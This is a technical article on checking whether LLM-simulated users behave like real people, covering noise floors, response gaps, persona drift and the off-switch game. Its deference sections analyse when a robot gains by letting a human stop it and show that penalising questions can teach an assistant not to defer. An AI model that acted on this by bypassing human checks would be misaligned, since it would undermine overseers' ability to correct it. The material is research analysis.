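The table lists seven checks, roughly from the least to the most demanding. Each compares simulated users with people and needs a noise floor, which comes from making the same comparison between two groups of real people. The last column gives example noise floors for groups of 100. In 95% of cases, two such groups would differ by less than the figure shown. For the item check, the figure is instead the typical correlation between the two groups.

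| Check | Statistic | Human data needed | Example of a noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | Difference in the average share of wrong choices | Choices with a known best answer | 3 points |
| Spread across people | Largest difference in the share of people at or below any given error rate | Many choices from each person | 19 points |
| Which items go wrong | Correlation between error rates, item by item | Many people answering the same items | Correlation of 0.80 |
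| Agreement on repeats | Difference in retest agreement | Unannounced repeats | 4 points |
| Dependence on recent events | Difference in choice rates one round, two rounds and so on after an event | Long runs of choices with feedback | 4 points |
| Links between answers | Difference in the correlation between two answers | Several answers from each person | 0.28 |
| Response to the assistant | Difference in how much behaviour changes when the assistant acts differently | People who met different assistant behaviour, ideally at random | 19 points |

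These examples assume that personal error rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that item error rates average 14% with a standard deviation of 7 points. They also assume that each person faces ten repeats and ten rare events, that the two linked answers are nearly unrelated, and that half of each group gets each kind of assistant. The remaining rates were measured in people: 76% for retest agreement, 67% for choosing an option again right after it caused a rare loss, and 20.5% and 8.2% for behaviour with the two assistants. The response check has a high floor because it compares one difference with another and each rate comes from only 50 people.

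To find the floor for their own data, designers can split their human participants into random halves a few hundred times and calculate the statistic between the halves each time. They have to split by person, not by answer. If 100 people make 50 choices each, treating the choices as 5,000 independent answers would put the floor for the overall error rate at 1.4 points instead of 2.8, and a good simulator might appear to fail.

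A simulator that stays below the floor isn't necessarily realistic. With few participants, the floor is so high that almost any simulator passes. Running all seven checks also makes false alarms likely. If the checks were independent, a new group of real people would fail at least one 30% of the time.

### The average user and the mix of users

Simulated users can match people's average behavior even when none of them behaves realistically. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek play a game of 100 rounds, choosing one of two planets to search for gold in each round. Both planets yielded gold a quarter of the time. On average, the models split their choices fairly evenly, as people did in an earlier study. But the standard deviation in the share of choices going to one planet was 18 percentage points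 across people and about 36 to 45 across runs of the models. It would be 50 if half the runs visited only the first planet and half only the second. At a temperature of 0, the model chose the same planet in 80 or more of the 100 rounds in at least 90% of runs.

The same problem can affect how simulated users behave in conversation. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. Each simulator received the real users' goals and pursued them with a fixed assistant. A language model then described the user's behavior in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to the assistant. A program sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters.

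If P(c) is the share of real conversations in cluster c and Q(c) is the share of simulated ones, the gap between them is

JS = ½ Σ P(c) log(P(c)/M(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) log(Q(c)/M(c)),

where M(c) is the average of P(c) and Q(c). The gap is 0 if the shares are identical. For the noise floor, the researchers matched each real conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal.

| | Coding | Writing |
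|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Largest gap of the 24 | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Even the best simulators differed from real users by about nine times the noise floor in coding and twenty times in writing. UserLM had the smallest gap in writing, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

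Some of the gap may come from the assistants, because the real users had talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones talked to a Qwen model. The two sets of real users did not differ in this way. The size of the gap also depends on using the descriptions. When Mehri and colleagues applied the same method to the raw conversations, they found only small gaps. But the clusters do seem meaningful. When 15 people saw three descriptions, two of them from the same cluster, they picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

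The clusters also show which kinds of user behaviour a simulator misses and which it adds. In coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced users who write tersely and give blunt orders, and it added users who say thanks and goodbye a lot. Drawing each conversation at random from Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 reduced the coding gap to 0.226, slightly better than either model alone. But mixing models helps only if they behave differently, and many of the 24 models behaved similarly.

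### Which choices go wrong, and whether they go wrong again

For the item check, a designer calculates how often people get each item wrong, does the same for simulated users, and correlates the two lists. Even a perfect simulator would not reach a correlation of 1, because chance affects both lists. The highest correlation to expect is

V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the true error rates across items and E is the variance that chance adds to each measured rate. In the example in the table, V is 7², or 49. With 100 people per item and an average error rate of 14%, E is about 12, so a perfect simulator would score about 0.80.

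People make most of their errors on close calls. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), language models that answered without a reasoning step were often almost equally likely to take a gamble however much it was worth. A simulated user that behaved this way would make nearly as many errors on clear choices as on close ones, which this check should catch.

The repeat check should likewise separate close choices from clear ones, because average retest agreement hides the difference between them. Designers should also count how many errors are repeated in the retest, since people repeat some of theirs.

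The simulated user should remember as much as people did in the human test. If people were asked again after several weeks, they will have forgotten most of their answers, so a new run with the same persona and stored preferences is a reasonable counterpart. If they answered twice in one sitting, the simulated user should also have the earlier part of the conversation.

### Reactions to recent events

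Someone who makes the same kind of choice many times also reacts to what has just happened. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) compared 110 people with agents built on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each player did one of four tasks, choosing between two options 100 times. Players didn't know the odds, but after each choice they saw what both options had paid. In one task, option A always paid 0, while option B paid 1 point nine times out of ten and otherwise lost 10 points.

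Option B loses 0.1 points per round on average, but people chose it 71% of the time. The agents chose it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and how the program presented the history. Judging by these totals, people and agents both give too little weight to a rare loss.

Round by round, the agents and people behaved quite differently. After a loss of 10 points, the agents avoided option B for one round and then largely went back to it. People were most likely to choose B three rounds after the loss, then became less likely to choose it in later rounds. Their choices followed the same wave in a task where the rare event was a large gain. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this to people looking for patterns in the outcomes, even when there are none.

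Surprises also made people switch, sometimes to the option that had just done badly. Among people who had chosen A, 58% switched to B after seeing B lose 10 points, compared with 48% after seeing it win 1 point. None of the agents did this. Across the four tasks, a rule of always picking the option that scored higher in the last round matched 78% to 91% of the agents' choices and 67% of people's. In the task with the rare loss, this rule chooses B about 90% of the time, so the agents' totals came from a much simpler process than people's.

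A designer runs this check by plotting how often users choose an option one round after an event, two rounds after it, and so on. The check requires a lot of data. With about 25 people per task, the study had roughly 250 rare losses in the first task. If the researchers had split these people into halves, the two curves could easily have differed by 11 points at any one round. The study alone could confirm only a large wave, but earlier experiments had found the same pattern.

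Both models are now old, and nobody asked the agents to imitate a person. The closest test of newer models is the planet game, in which Wang and colleagues found nearly the opposite fault. At a temperature of 0, the models switched planets after only 3% to 9% of the visits in which they found no gold. One important difference between the games is that the models in the planet game never saw what the other planet would have given them. Changing the temperature had little effect on the models' basic strategy in either study.

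Models also react to feedback more strongly than people in some tasks and less strongly in others. Zhang and colleagues found that every model they tested reacted less than people did to new sales figures when forecasting demand. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports that models overreacted in its group game. The slope relating a group's adjustment to the feedback it had received averaged −1.39 for models and ranged from −0.59 to −1.05 for people. A designer therefore can't fix the problem by making every simulated user react less.

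Limiting a model's memory may not fix this either. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people looking for potion recipes often worked through the ingredients in the order they appeared on screen, about 13 times per person on average. No model showed a similar habit, even when the researchers shortened its context to approximate human memory.

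### Links between answers

A simulated user can match people's error rate on each question and still give answers that correlate too strongly with each other. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of 11 interventions about climate change or none. They had three small models, now fairly old, simulate each participant's answers. The correlation between belief in climate change and willingness to act on it was only 0.11 among people but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers, even though the program asked the model about belief and action separately.

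A designer would need about 180 people and 180 simulated users for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. If the difference went undetected, an assistant could learn to assume that a customer who says she cares about emissions will also pay extra for the cleaner flight.

Simulated users can also give reasons that don't fit their choices. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) asked 94 women in India how likely they were to buy each of three sunscreens, and why. Knowing a woman's reasons reduced the average error in predicting her rating from 0.86 to 0.63 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then had a language model infer reasons from what they knew about each woman and product, and tested the inferred reasons on 30 difficult cases.

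| Reasons used for the prediction | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.28 |
| None | 1.76 |
| Real reasons shuffled between cases | 1.85 |
| Inferred by the model | 2.28 |

So the model's reasons were worse than no reasons. It tended to repeat a product's selling points, even when they had put the woman off. For instance, one woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, but a model might list them as a selling point. The gap is probably smaller in ordinary cases. Because the women explained their ratings afterwards, some of their reasons may be after-the-fact justifications. That matters less here, since the aim is for simulated reasons to be as informative about choices as people's reasons are.

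### Level and response

Most comparisons between simulated users and people measure level, which is how often a user does something. A developer who changes an assistant also needs to know about response, which is how much the user's behaviour changes as a result. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) separates the two using WildChat conversations in which the assistant either challenged or endorsed something the user had said. Simulators received each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. A judge model decided whether each real or simulated message pushed back, for example by disputing the assistant's reply or insisting on the original claim.

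The gap in response is

D = (C − E for simulated users) − (C − E for real users),

where C and E are the rates of pushback after a challenge and after an endorsement. A simulator that pushes back 10 points too often in both situations still has a D of 0.

| Simulator | Real users, C and E | Simulated users, C and E | D (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.5% and 8.2% | 27.1% and 27.1% | −12 |
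| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19.7% and 7.9% | 33.8% and 25.6% | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.4% and 9.4% | 50.0% and 33.0% | +5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.2% and 9.4% | 43.4% and 23.6% | +8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.2% and 9.4% | 13.5% and 7.1% | −5 |

GPT-6 Luna pushed back just as often when the assistant agreed with it as when it disagreed. Two groups of real users as large as Luna's test set would differ in C − E by less than about 5 points 95% of the time, so Luna's 12-point gap from real users is well above the noise floor. The Claude models had only about 200 conversations each, which raises the floor to about 14 points, and none of them differs clearly from people in response. Yet Sonnet and Opus pushed back at least twice as often as real users, so they fail the simplest check, the overall rate of pushback, despite passing the most demanding one.

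Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a user's claim, Luna pushed back 16% of the time if the judge considered the claim correct and 58% if not. Real users pushed back 7% and 12% of the time. In one conversation about black holes, the assistant endorsed a user's mistaken argument. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, corrected it.

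Huang tried two remedies. Showing Luna three real users' replies to similar messages reduced its pushback to about 24%, closer to the human level but still too high, and Luna pushed back as often after endorsements as after challenges. Telling Luna to rely only on what the user had shown they knew, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, made its response close to people's. But that prompt named the cue being tested, so Luna may simply have followed instructions. It still disputed incorrect challenges about as often as before.

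These results depend on a judge model from the same family as Luna. The gap had the same direction with a second judge, but was near zero with a third in 100 conversations. Luna also often answered a challenge with "I meant ...", and counting the disguised insistence in these replies as pushback would shrink the gap to between 5 and 8 points. Challenges and endorsements were not assigned at random, so the conversations with each may differ in other ways. The conversations include only clear challenges, and the main figures leave out people who stopped replying.

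The climate experiment avoids the assignment problem because it assigned the interventions at random. Li and Ji compared the language models with two simple regression models. Errors in individual answers were similar, at 24 to 26 points for the language models and 23 to 24 for the regressions. But the language models' errors in the effects of the interventions were about twice as large as the regressions', at roughly 9 points against 4.

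The prompt that best reproduced people's answers, which showed the model how similar people had answered, increased the error in the effects for eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome, in one case from 8 to 44 points. Another prompt, which had the model reason from a theory of values and norms, usually reduced the error in the effects, but it raised GPT-4o-mini's correlation between belief and action to 0.75, even further from the human 0.11. Improving a simulator on one check can thus worsen it on another, so a designer should rerun all relevant checks after each change.

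### Customers who lose interest

How simulated users respond matters particularly when an assistant tries to persuade them. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom ended up paying. A simulator wrote the customer's next message at several points in a sample of these conversations. A judge model then rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

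After a sales pitch, 45% of real messages and 75% of simulated ones showed the customer considering the purchase. After a neutral question, the figures were 4% and 5%. An assistant that practised on these simulated customers would overestimate how well pitches work.

Chen also compared customers who eventually paid with those who didn't. The simulated customers were 0.09 steps too keen for buyers and 0.40 steps too keen for non-buyers. With a prompt mentioning that customers may lose interest, they were 0.19 steps too reluctant for buyers and still 0.10 steps too keen for non-buyers. Chen concludes that the simulator still didn't distinguish customers who should leave without buying from those who shouldn't.

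But a perfect simulator would have much the same problem. Suppose two customers have had identical conversations so far. One types "busy" and never pays, while the other asks the price and later pays. A simulator that sees the same history for both can at best produce each reply half the time, so it will seem too keen beside the first customer and too reluctant beside the second. To find out how much of the difference is a real fault, researchers would have to repeat the comparison using replies from other customers with similar histories instead of the simulator's. The result for sales pitches doesn't have this problem, because it depends on what the agent has just said, not on what the customer does later.

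### When the simulated user becomes someone else

Comparing a simulated user's responses to two assistants is valid only if the user is the same person in both conversations. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Intervention* that this often isn't the case. A short persona leaves most details about a person unspecified, and the model fills them in from the conversation. A simulated 30-year-old man may become a serious athlete when a health coach uses technical terms, and someone much less active when the coach speaks generally. If he prefers one coach, that may be because the two coaches were talking to different people.

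The researchers suggest asking about things the assistant can't have changed, such as the user's race or citizenship. They compare the answers with

TVD = ½ Σ |P₁(z) − P₂(z)|,

where P₁(z) and P₂(z) are the shares of runs that give answer z with each assistant. Suppose a simulated traveller says she flies every month in 20% of runs with one assistant and 50% with the other. The TVD is then 0.3. Chance alone would produce about 0.08 on average if the true share were 20% both times and there were 30 runs with each assistant, so the noise floor has to come from repeat runs with the same assistant.

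Lin and colleagues ran this test on survey questions and on conversations in which an assistant praised or criticised a book or film. With most models, the simulated people drifted apart. Adding details to the persona often helped, especially if they were closely related to the question. General details such as income and education sometimes made the drift worse at first. For an airline assistant, specifying how often the traveller flies and whether she has missed a connection before would probably help more than specifying her education.

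### Which checks a designer needs

Few projects need a simulated user that passes all seven checks. A developer who wants to know whether a booking can still be completed after a mistyped date can use a simulated user that mistypes every date. The unrealistically high error rate helps here, because it exposes any fault sooner.

A developer who wants to predict how often an assistant will succeed with the public needs simulated users who match real people in their overall error rate and in how much that rate varies from person to person. For choosing between two assistants, it matters more that simulated users respond to the differences between them, because users who ignore those differences can't show which assistant is better. If simulated users are equally overcooperative with both assistants, the effect may cancel out of the comparison. But very cooperative users could push both success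 rates close to 100% and hide a real difference.

A developer needs the item check to decide what to fix. An assistant that remembers its users needs simulated users who answer repeated questions realistically and whose answers are realistically linked. One that gives daily advice also needs them to react realistically to recent events. How simulated users respond to the assistant matters most in training, because training keeps shifting the assistant's behaviour toward whatever they reward. A designer studying deference needs simulated users who answer repeated close calls realistically and respond realistically when the assistant disagrees with them.

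A simulator's results also apply only to the model and settings that produced them. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), GPT-5 made the right final choice 52% of the time without extended reasoning and 80% with it. Without extended reasoning, the model gathered information almost regardless of what it had already seen. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that newer OpenAI models choose with less noise than people. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models become more human-like in tasks about preferences but often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs. Upgrading the model could therefore make a simulated traveller's taste in flights more realistic but her estimates of delays less realistic.

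## What the errors do to the assistant

Developers add errors to simulated users to learn about an assistant, such as whether it should ask before it acts. The answer can depend on which mistakes the user makes, even if the number stays the same. Deference shows this with a few lines of arithmetic.

### When asking first is worthwhile

The robot in *The Off-Switch Game* can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait to see whether the human stops it. Carrying out the plan is worth U to the human, and being off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for her, but only she knows U, and she can't simply write it down for the robot.

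If she never errs, waiting is at least as good as the other two choices, because she lets good plans through and stops bad ones. Her errors make waiting less valuable, because she may stop a good plan or let a harmful one through. A robot that is already certain its plan is good has nothing to gain by consulting her, and if she can err, she might stop the plan. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

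Her decision also has to depend on how good the plan is. If she presses the switch at random, waiting never beats the better of the robot's other two choices.

The game models the human's errors with Boltzmann choice, but it divides U by β, where many other researchers multiply. Here, a β of 0 means the human is perfectly rational, and a very large β means she chooses at random. Anyone who copies a value of β from a paper should first check whether that paper multiplies or divides by it.

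### One error rate, three answers

Suppose a travel assistant wants to move a customer to an earlier connection. Nine times out of ten the change suits her and is worth +1. One time in ten it clashes with a meeting she hasn't mentioned and is worth −4. Only she can tell the two cases apart. Moving her without asking is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4, or 0.5, on average. If she never erred, asking her would be worth 0.9.

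Now suppose she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Asking her is worth

0.9(1 − e₊) − 0.4e₋,

where e₊ is the chance that she refuses a change that suits her and e₋ is the chance that she approves one that harms her. The table shows three ways to reach the same 10%.

| How she errs | Refuses a good change | Approves a harmful change | Value of asking | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
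| Boltzmann choice, β ≈ 2.08 | 11.1% | 0.02% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Tremble | 10% | 10% | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Every error is on a harmful change | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

(With β the other way round, as in the original game, 2.08 becomes about 0.48.)

The Boltzmann customer errs mostly when little is at stake, and here less is at stake with a good change than with a bad one. Nearly all her errors are therefore refusals of good changes, each a loss of 1. The third customer approves everything. She is right 90% of the time only because 90% of the changes are good, so the assistant gains nothing by asking her. If the question took even a little of her time, the assistant would do better to act without asking.

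Simulated users built on language models tend to agree too readily, so a developer could realistically end up with one like the third customer. A developer who looked only at her error rate would see nothing wrong with her.

The assistant can also tolerate more error from some of the three customers than from others. Asking is better than acting at once as long as the Boltzmann customer errs less than about 36% of the time. The limit is about 31% for the customer with a tremble, and 10% for a customer whose errors are all on harmful changes. A customer who approves nine requests in ten without reading them errs 18% of the time, and asking her is worth only 0.45, compared with 0.72 for a Boltzmann customer with the same error rate.

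Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give the general version of this calculation. They let the human's reliability differ between good and harmful plans, which makes waiting worth

p₊(1 − e₊)u₊ + p₋e₋u₋.

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the plan is good and that it is harmful, and u₊ and u₋ are its average values in those two cases. The robot's probability distribution over U can have any shape, whereas the original analysis of human error assumed a bell curve.

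The averages can mislead, however, if the human's errors depend on how harmful a plan is. Suppose half of the harmful changes cause the traveller a loss of 1 and half a loss of 7, so the average is still 4, and she approves half of all harmful changes. The formula gives a loss of 0.20 per request from those approvals. The true loss is 0.05 if she approves only the mild changes and 0.35 if she approves only the severe ones. A designer who expects people to miss rare disasters should model those disasters separately.

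### When the robot has to learn her tastes first

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* adds a stage in which the robot learns what the human wants. In the paper's example, the human tells the robot which she prefers in each pair of risottos made with different amounts of butter. Her answers contain errors because random noise, drawn from a bell curve, affects how much she seems to like each risotto. The robot uses her answers to estimate her tastes and how uncertain that estimate is. It then comes up with a new recipe, and can cook it, stick with her old favourite or ask her.

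The paper criticises Wängberg and colleagues for treating a fallible human as one who sometimes tries to get the worst result for herself. That is an odd picture of a person, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, because with only two possible answers the wrong one is always the worse one.

A robot facing a human who errs should ask her only if it is unsure of her tastes, and how unsure it has to be depends on how noisy she is. In 1,000 simulations testing this, each with 30 noisy comparisons, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of her tastes, as an ordinary neural network would, never asked. Robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes asked, and it made little difference which of three methods they used to calculate it.

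The paper also tries a second kind of bounded rationality, in which the human can't tell two recipes apart if they are nearly equally good but never errs when the difference is larger. Under this model, a robot that knows her tastes exactly loses nothing by asking about clear cases and loses only on close ones. With bell-curve noise, it loses at least a little every time. When a confident robot can safely ask therefore depends on how human error is modeled.

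If each message carries a small penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never asks, even when the human makes no mistakes. A developer who penalises an assistant for every question during training may therefore be teaching it not to defer.

In these simulations the robot is given the human's noise level in advance. A real assistant isn't, and if it was trained on simulated users, it will have learned to expect the errors those users make.

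### Learning goals from imperfect choices

An assistant that expects the wrong errors can also misread what people want. Robotics researchers have studied this for years, because robots often have to work out a person's goals from what the person does. This requires a model of how people turn goals into actions, and the usual one is Boltzmann choice.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people who plan badly. A perfectly rational planner chooses the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected future value. The researchers changed one part of this calculation at a time. An optimist, for example, overrates the chance of good outcomes, and a short-sighted planner ignores anything more than a few steps ahead. A robot that knew exactly how each person planned had to infer their goals.

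The robot often learned more from irrational people. In 20 small random worlds, with 30 steps of behaviour to learn from, every kind of irrationality except a distorted view of gains and losses had some setting at which the robot did better than with a rational person.

In a driving simulation, a robot was better at inferring a driver's goal when the driver was short-sighted. A driver who planned far enough ahead merged into traffic in much the same way however much she cared about speed. A short-sighted driver left the road to overtake if she cared a lot about speed, and merged if she didn't. The robot had to choose among four possible goals, and after watching the far-sighted driver it gave the true one a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. After watching the most short-sighted driver, it gave the true goal a probability of about 50%.

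Boltzmann errors are similarly informative because they become rarer as the gap in utility grows, so their frequency indicates how much a traveller cares, whereas trembles give no evidence of how strong her preference is. An assistant trained on Boltzmann users could learn to treat frequent reversals as a sign of indifference, and would then misjudge anyone whose errors are trembles.

The gains from irrationality disappear if the robot has the wrong model of the person. When Chan and colleagues had the robot assume Boltzmann choice for people with other biases, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. The wrong model did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward nearby because she never considered the larger one further off, and the robot concluded that she valued the two about equally.

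But the robot didn't need a perfect model. When it knew the kind of irrationality and was wrong only about the amount, it often did much better than when it assumed Boltzmann choice. A robot with the wrong formula for short-sightedness also did better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. All of these people were simulated, and by default the robot assumed a β of 10 for everyone, so some of the damage may have come from overestimating how reliable people are.

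### Fitting β, and what it can't fix

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured β instead of assuming it. They gave each simulated person known goals, watched how well the person pursued them, and chose the β that best fit the person's behavior. The robot then used this β to infer new goals from the person's demonstrations, choices between two routes, or the moment when they stopped the robot.

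A fitted β usually led to better inferences from demonstrations than the common default of 1, even for people who were short-sighted or attended only to the most intense moments of an experience. It didn't help with optimists. Even where fitting helped, the robot often did much worse than one that knew the person's actual bias.

Optimists have wrong beliefs about what will happen, and Boltzmann choice cannot represent wrong beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the value of every option exactly. Its errors come only from randomness in choosing, so no value of β describes well a traveller who books the wrong fare because she misunderstands the rules.

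A designer who has to guess β should guess low, because overestimating it does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the traveller picks the worse of two flights by mistake, and the gap in utility is 2. If the assistant assumes β = 1, it gives such a slip a 12% chance, so her true preferences remain plausible after she makes one. If it assumes β = 5, it gives the slip only a 0.005% chance, so a single slip almost rules out her true preferences.

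Ghosal and colleagues also tried their method with seven people, who guided a robot using deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β helped the robot learn from these clumsy demonstrations, but made little difference when people only compared routes, which they did almost perfectly. The sample is small, but the result suggests measuring β separately for each way a user gives information.

People may also have fewer options than the assistant thinks. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that, in the most extreme case, this mistake can lead a robot to infer the opposite of what someone wants. For example, a simulated traveller who has forgotten about the cheapest flight can look like one who dislikes it. The paper found that some wrong assumptions about people's options do much less damage than others.

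No model of people will ever be exact, so it matters how quickly small errors in the model turn into large errors about goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a discouraging result and an encouraging one. An arbitrarily small error in the model can ruin the inference, but the proof places that error on exactly the actions the robot happens to have recorded. Under a smoothness condition that excludes such cases,

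expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the average difference between the assumed and real choice probabilities in the situations the person meets, and c measures how sharply those probabilities depend on the goal. Halving D therefore halves the limit on the error about the goal.

The researchers then recorded ten people landing a spacecraft in a video game, and trained a model to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot's estimate of where the pilot was trying to land improved steadily as its model of the pilot came closer to this imitation. This is compatible with what Chan and colleagues found, since mistaking a short-sighted person for a Boltzmann chooser is not a small error. But Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

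### When most of the answers are wrong

These studies used small worlds and video games, but developers make the same assumption when they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between two replies, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. Developers usually assume Boltzmann choice with a single β for everyone.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested what happens when raters share a bias. They used questions that tend to trip people up, each with one correct answer and one that reflects a known bias. A program simulated the raters and preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two sets of questions, a language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training on these choices, and about 1.7% of the time after training with β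 fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.

It is easy to see why no fixed β helped. The reward model looks for scores that make the biased answer win 75% of the time, which requires

β × (score of biased answer − score of correct answer) = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The gap between the scores is 1.1 with β = 1 and 11 with β = 0.1, but the biased answer scores higher either way. A Boltzmann chooser with a positive β never picks the worse option more than half the time, so under this model, the raters' choices can only mean that they like the biased answer.

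To remedy this, the researchers gave each choice its own β. A second language model estimated how likely it was that the chosen answer reflected a bias. The program then set β close to 0 for suspicious choices, so they counted for little, and closer to 1 for the rest. Accuracy rose to 67.6%. With five biased choices for every correct one, it was still 53.5%.

The remedy depends on a judge that recognises the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge spotted more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 points higher than with a fixed β. For the four kinds on which it was close to guessing, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's verdicts where it was usually wrong.

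These questions have correct answers, but a traveller's wish for a window seat isn't right or wrong. A judge that discounted her choice as a bias might overrule something she really wants, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism.

### Eight simulated builders

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared several models of the human in a much larger task. A player builds a house in the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The assistant has to infer the design from what the player does, out of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. This is an assistance game, in which the human and the assistant share a goal that only the human knows at first. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that the problem of getting an AI to accept shutdown can be treated as a special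 case of such a game.

The researchers made eight simulated builders. Two learned to build by trial and error, one of them with a method that approximates Boltzmann choice. Three learned to imitate recordings of five people. The other three combined imitation with planning. The table compares four of the eight, working alone, with real people.

| Builder | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes | Error in predicting people's actions (cross-entropy) |
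|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error, near-rational | 97% | 100% | 6.85 |
| Trial and error, approximately Boltzmann | 96% | 100% | 12.23 |
| Imitation | 17% | 71% | 1.89 |
| Imitation with planning | 44% | 91% | 1.98 |
| Real people | 42% | 95% | – |

The imitators predicted people's next actions best but built too slowly, probably because small mistakes accumulated. Adding planning brought their speed close to people's and made their predictions only slightly less accurate.

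Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one assistant with each builder and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the two trial-and-error builders did worst, both in how much of the house was finished and in how much work they saved the builder. Those trained with the planning imitators did best. The researchers take this as evidence against modelling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational.

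The evidence is stronger against the first than the second. Both trial-and-error builders had almost finished the house after five minutes, when people were less than halfway, so an assistant that practised with them had little time to be useful. A Boltzmann builder with a lower β, slowed to human speed, might have been a better training partner, but none of the eight builders was like that. Six of the eight also came from recordings of the same five people, which favoured assistants trained with one of those six.

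A test with 16 people supports the general approach. Each person built the same house four times: alone, with an assistant trained with a planning imitator, with an assistant trained to copy a human helper, and with an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with the first assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the other assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

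This test shows that an assistant can learn from imperfect simulated people and then help real ones. But no one in it played with an assistant trained on a rational or Boltzmann builder, so it doesn't show that the kind of imperfection made the difference.

The test with 283 writers in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* came closer, because people compared assistants trained with different simulators. The study also tested its assistants on simulators they had not trained with. Assistants trained with role-playing models were at most 1.0 points behind the best assistant when a role-playing model played the user, but 2.2 points behind when the learned user model did. A developer who tested each assistant only with the simulator it was trained with would have missed most of that gap.

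A simulator can also be wrong about people and still train a useful assistant. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant practised asking questions of simulated users who lost patience according to a simple rule. What it learned carried over to real people. However, they answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, which the rule did not predict. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have told the assistant enough.

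### Does the conclusion survive a different kind of error?

A wrong error model sometimes ruins a result but can also hardly matter, so developers should check how much their results depend on the one they use. The usual method is sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the experiment under different assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes.

*InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test of assistants that guide someone through a task, used four different language models to play the human. Changing the model altered an assistant's score by at most 3 tasks out of 36. For one assistant, simulated and real participants agreed about as closely as the real participants agreed with one another.

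That is reassuring about the choice of model but less informative about the kind of error. All four models followed the same instructions for playing the human, so they may have had the same faults. A fuller analysis would vary the errors.

1. Write down the conclusion in a form that could turn out to be false, such as "asking first is better than acting at once".
2. Build several simulated users with the same overall error rate but different errors. One could use Boltzmann choice, another a tremble and a third a memory limit, and a fourth could approve too much.
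3. Repeat the test with half and with double the error rate measured in people.
4. If the assistant learns from simulated users, train a copy with each kind and test every copy with all of them, including one kind that no copy has met.
5. Report each result separately, because an average can hide a reversal.

The *B-Pref* experiments did not test combinations of faults. Developers should also try a few, because a forgetful customer who agrees too readily may cause problems that neither fault causes alone.

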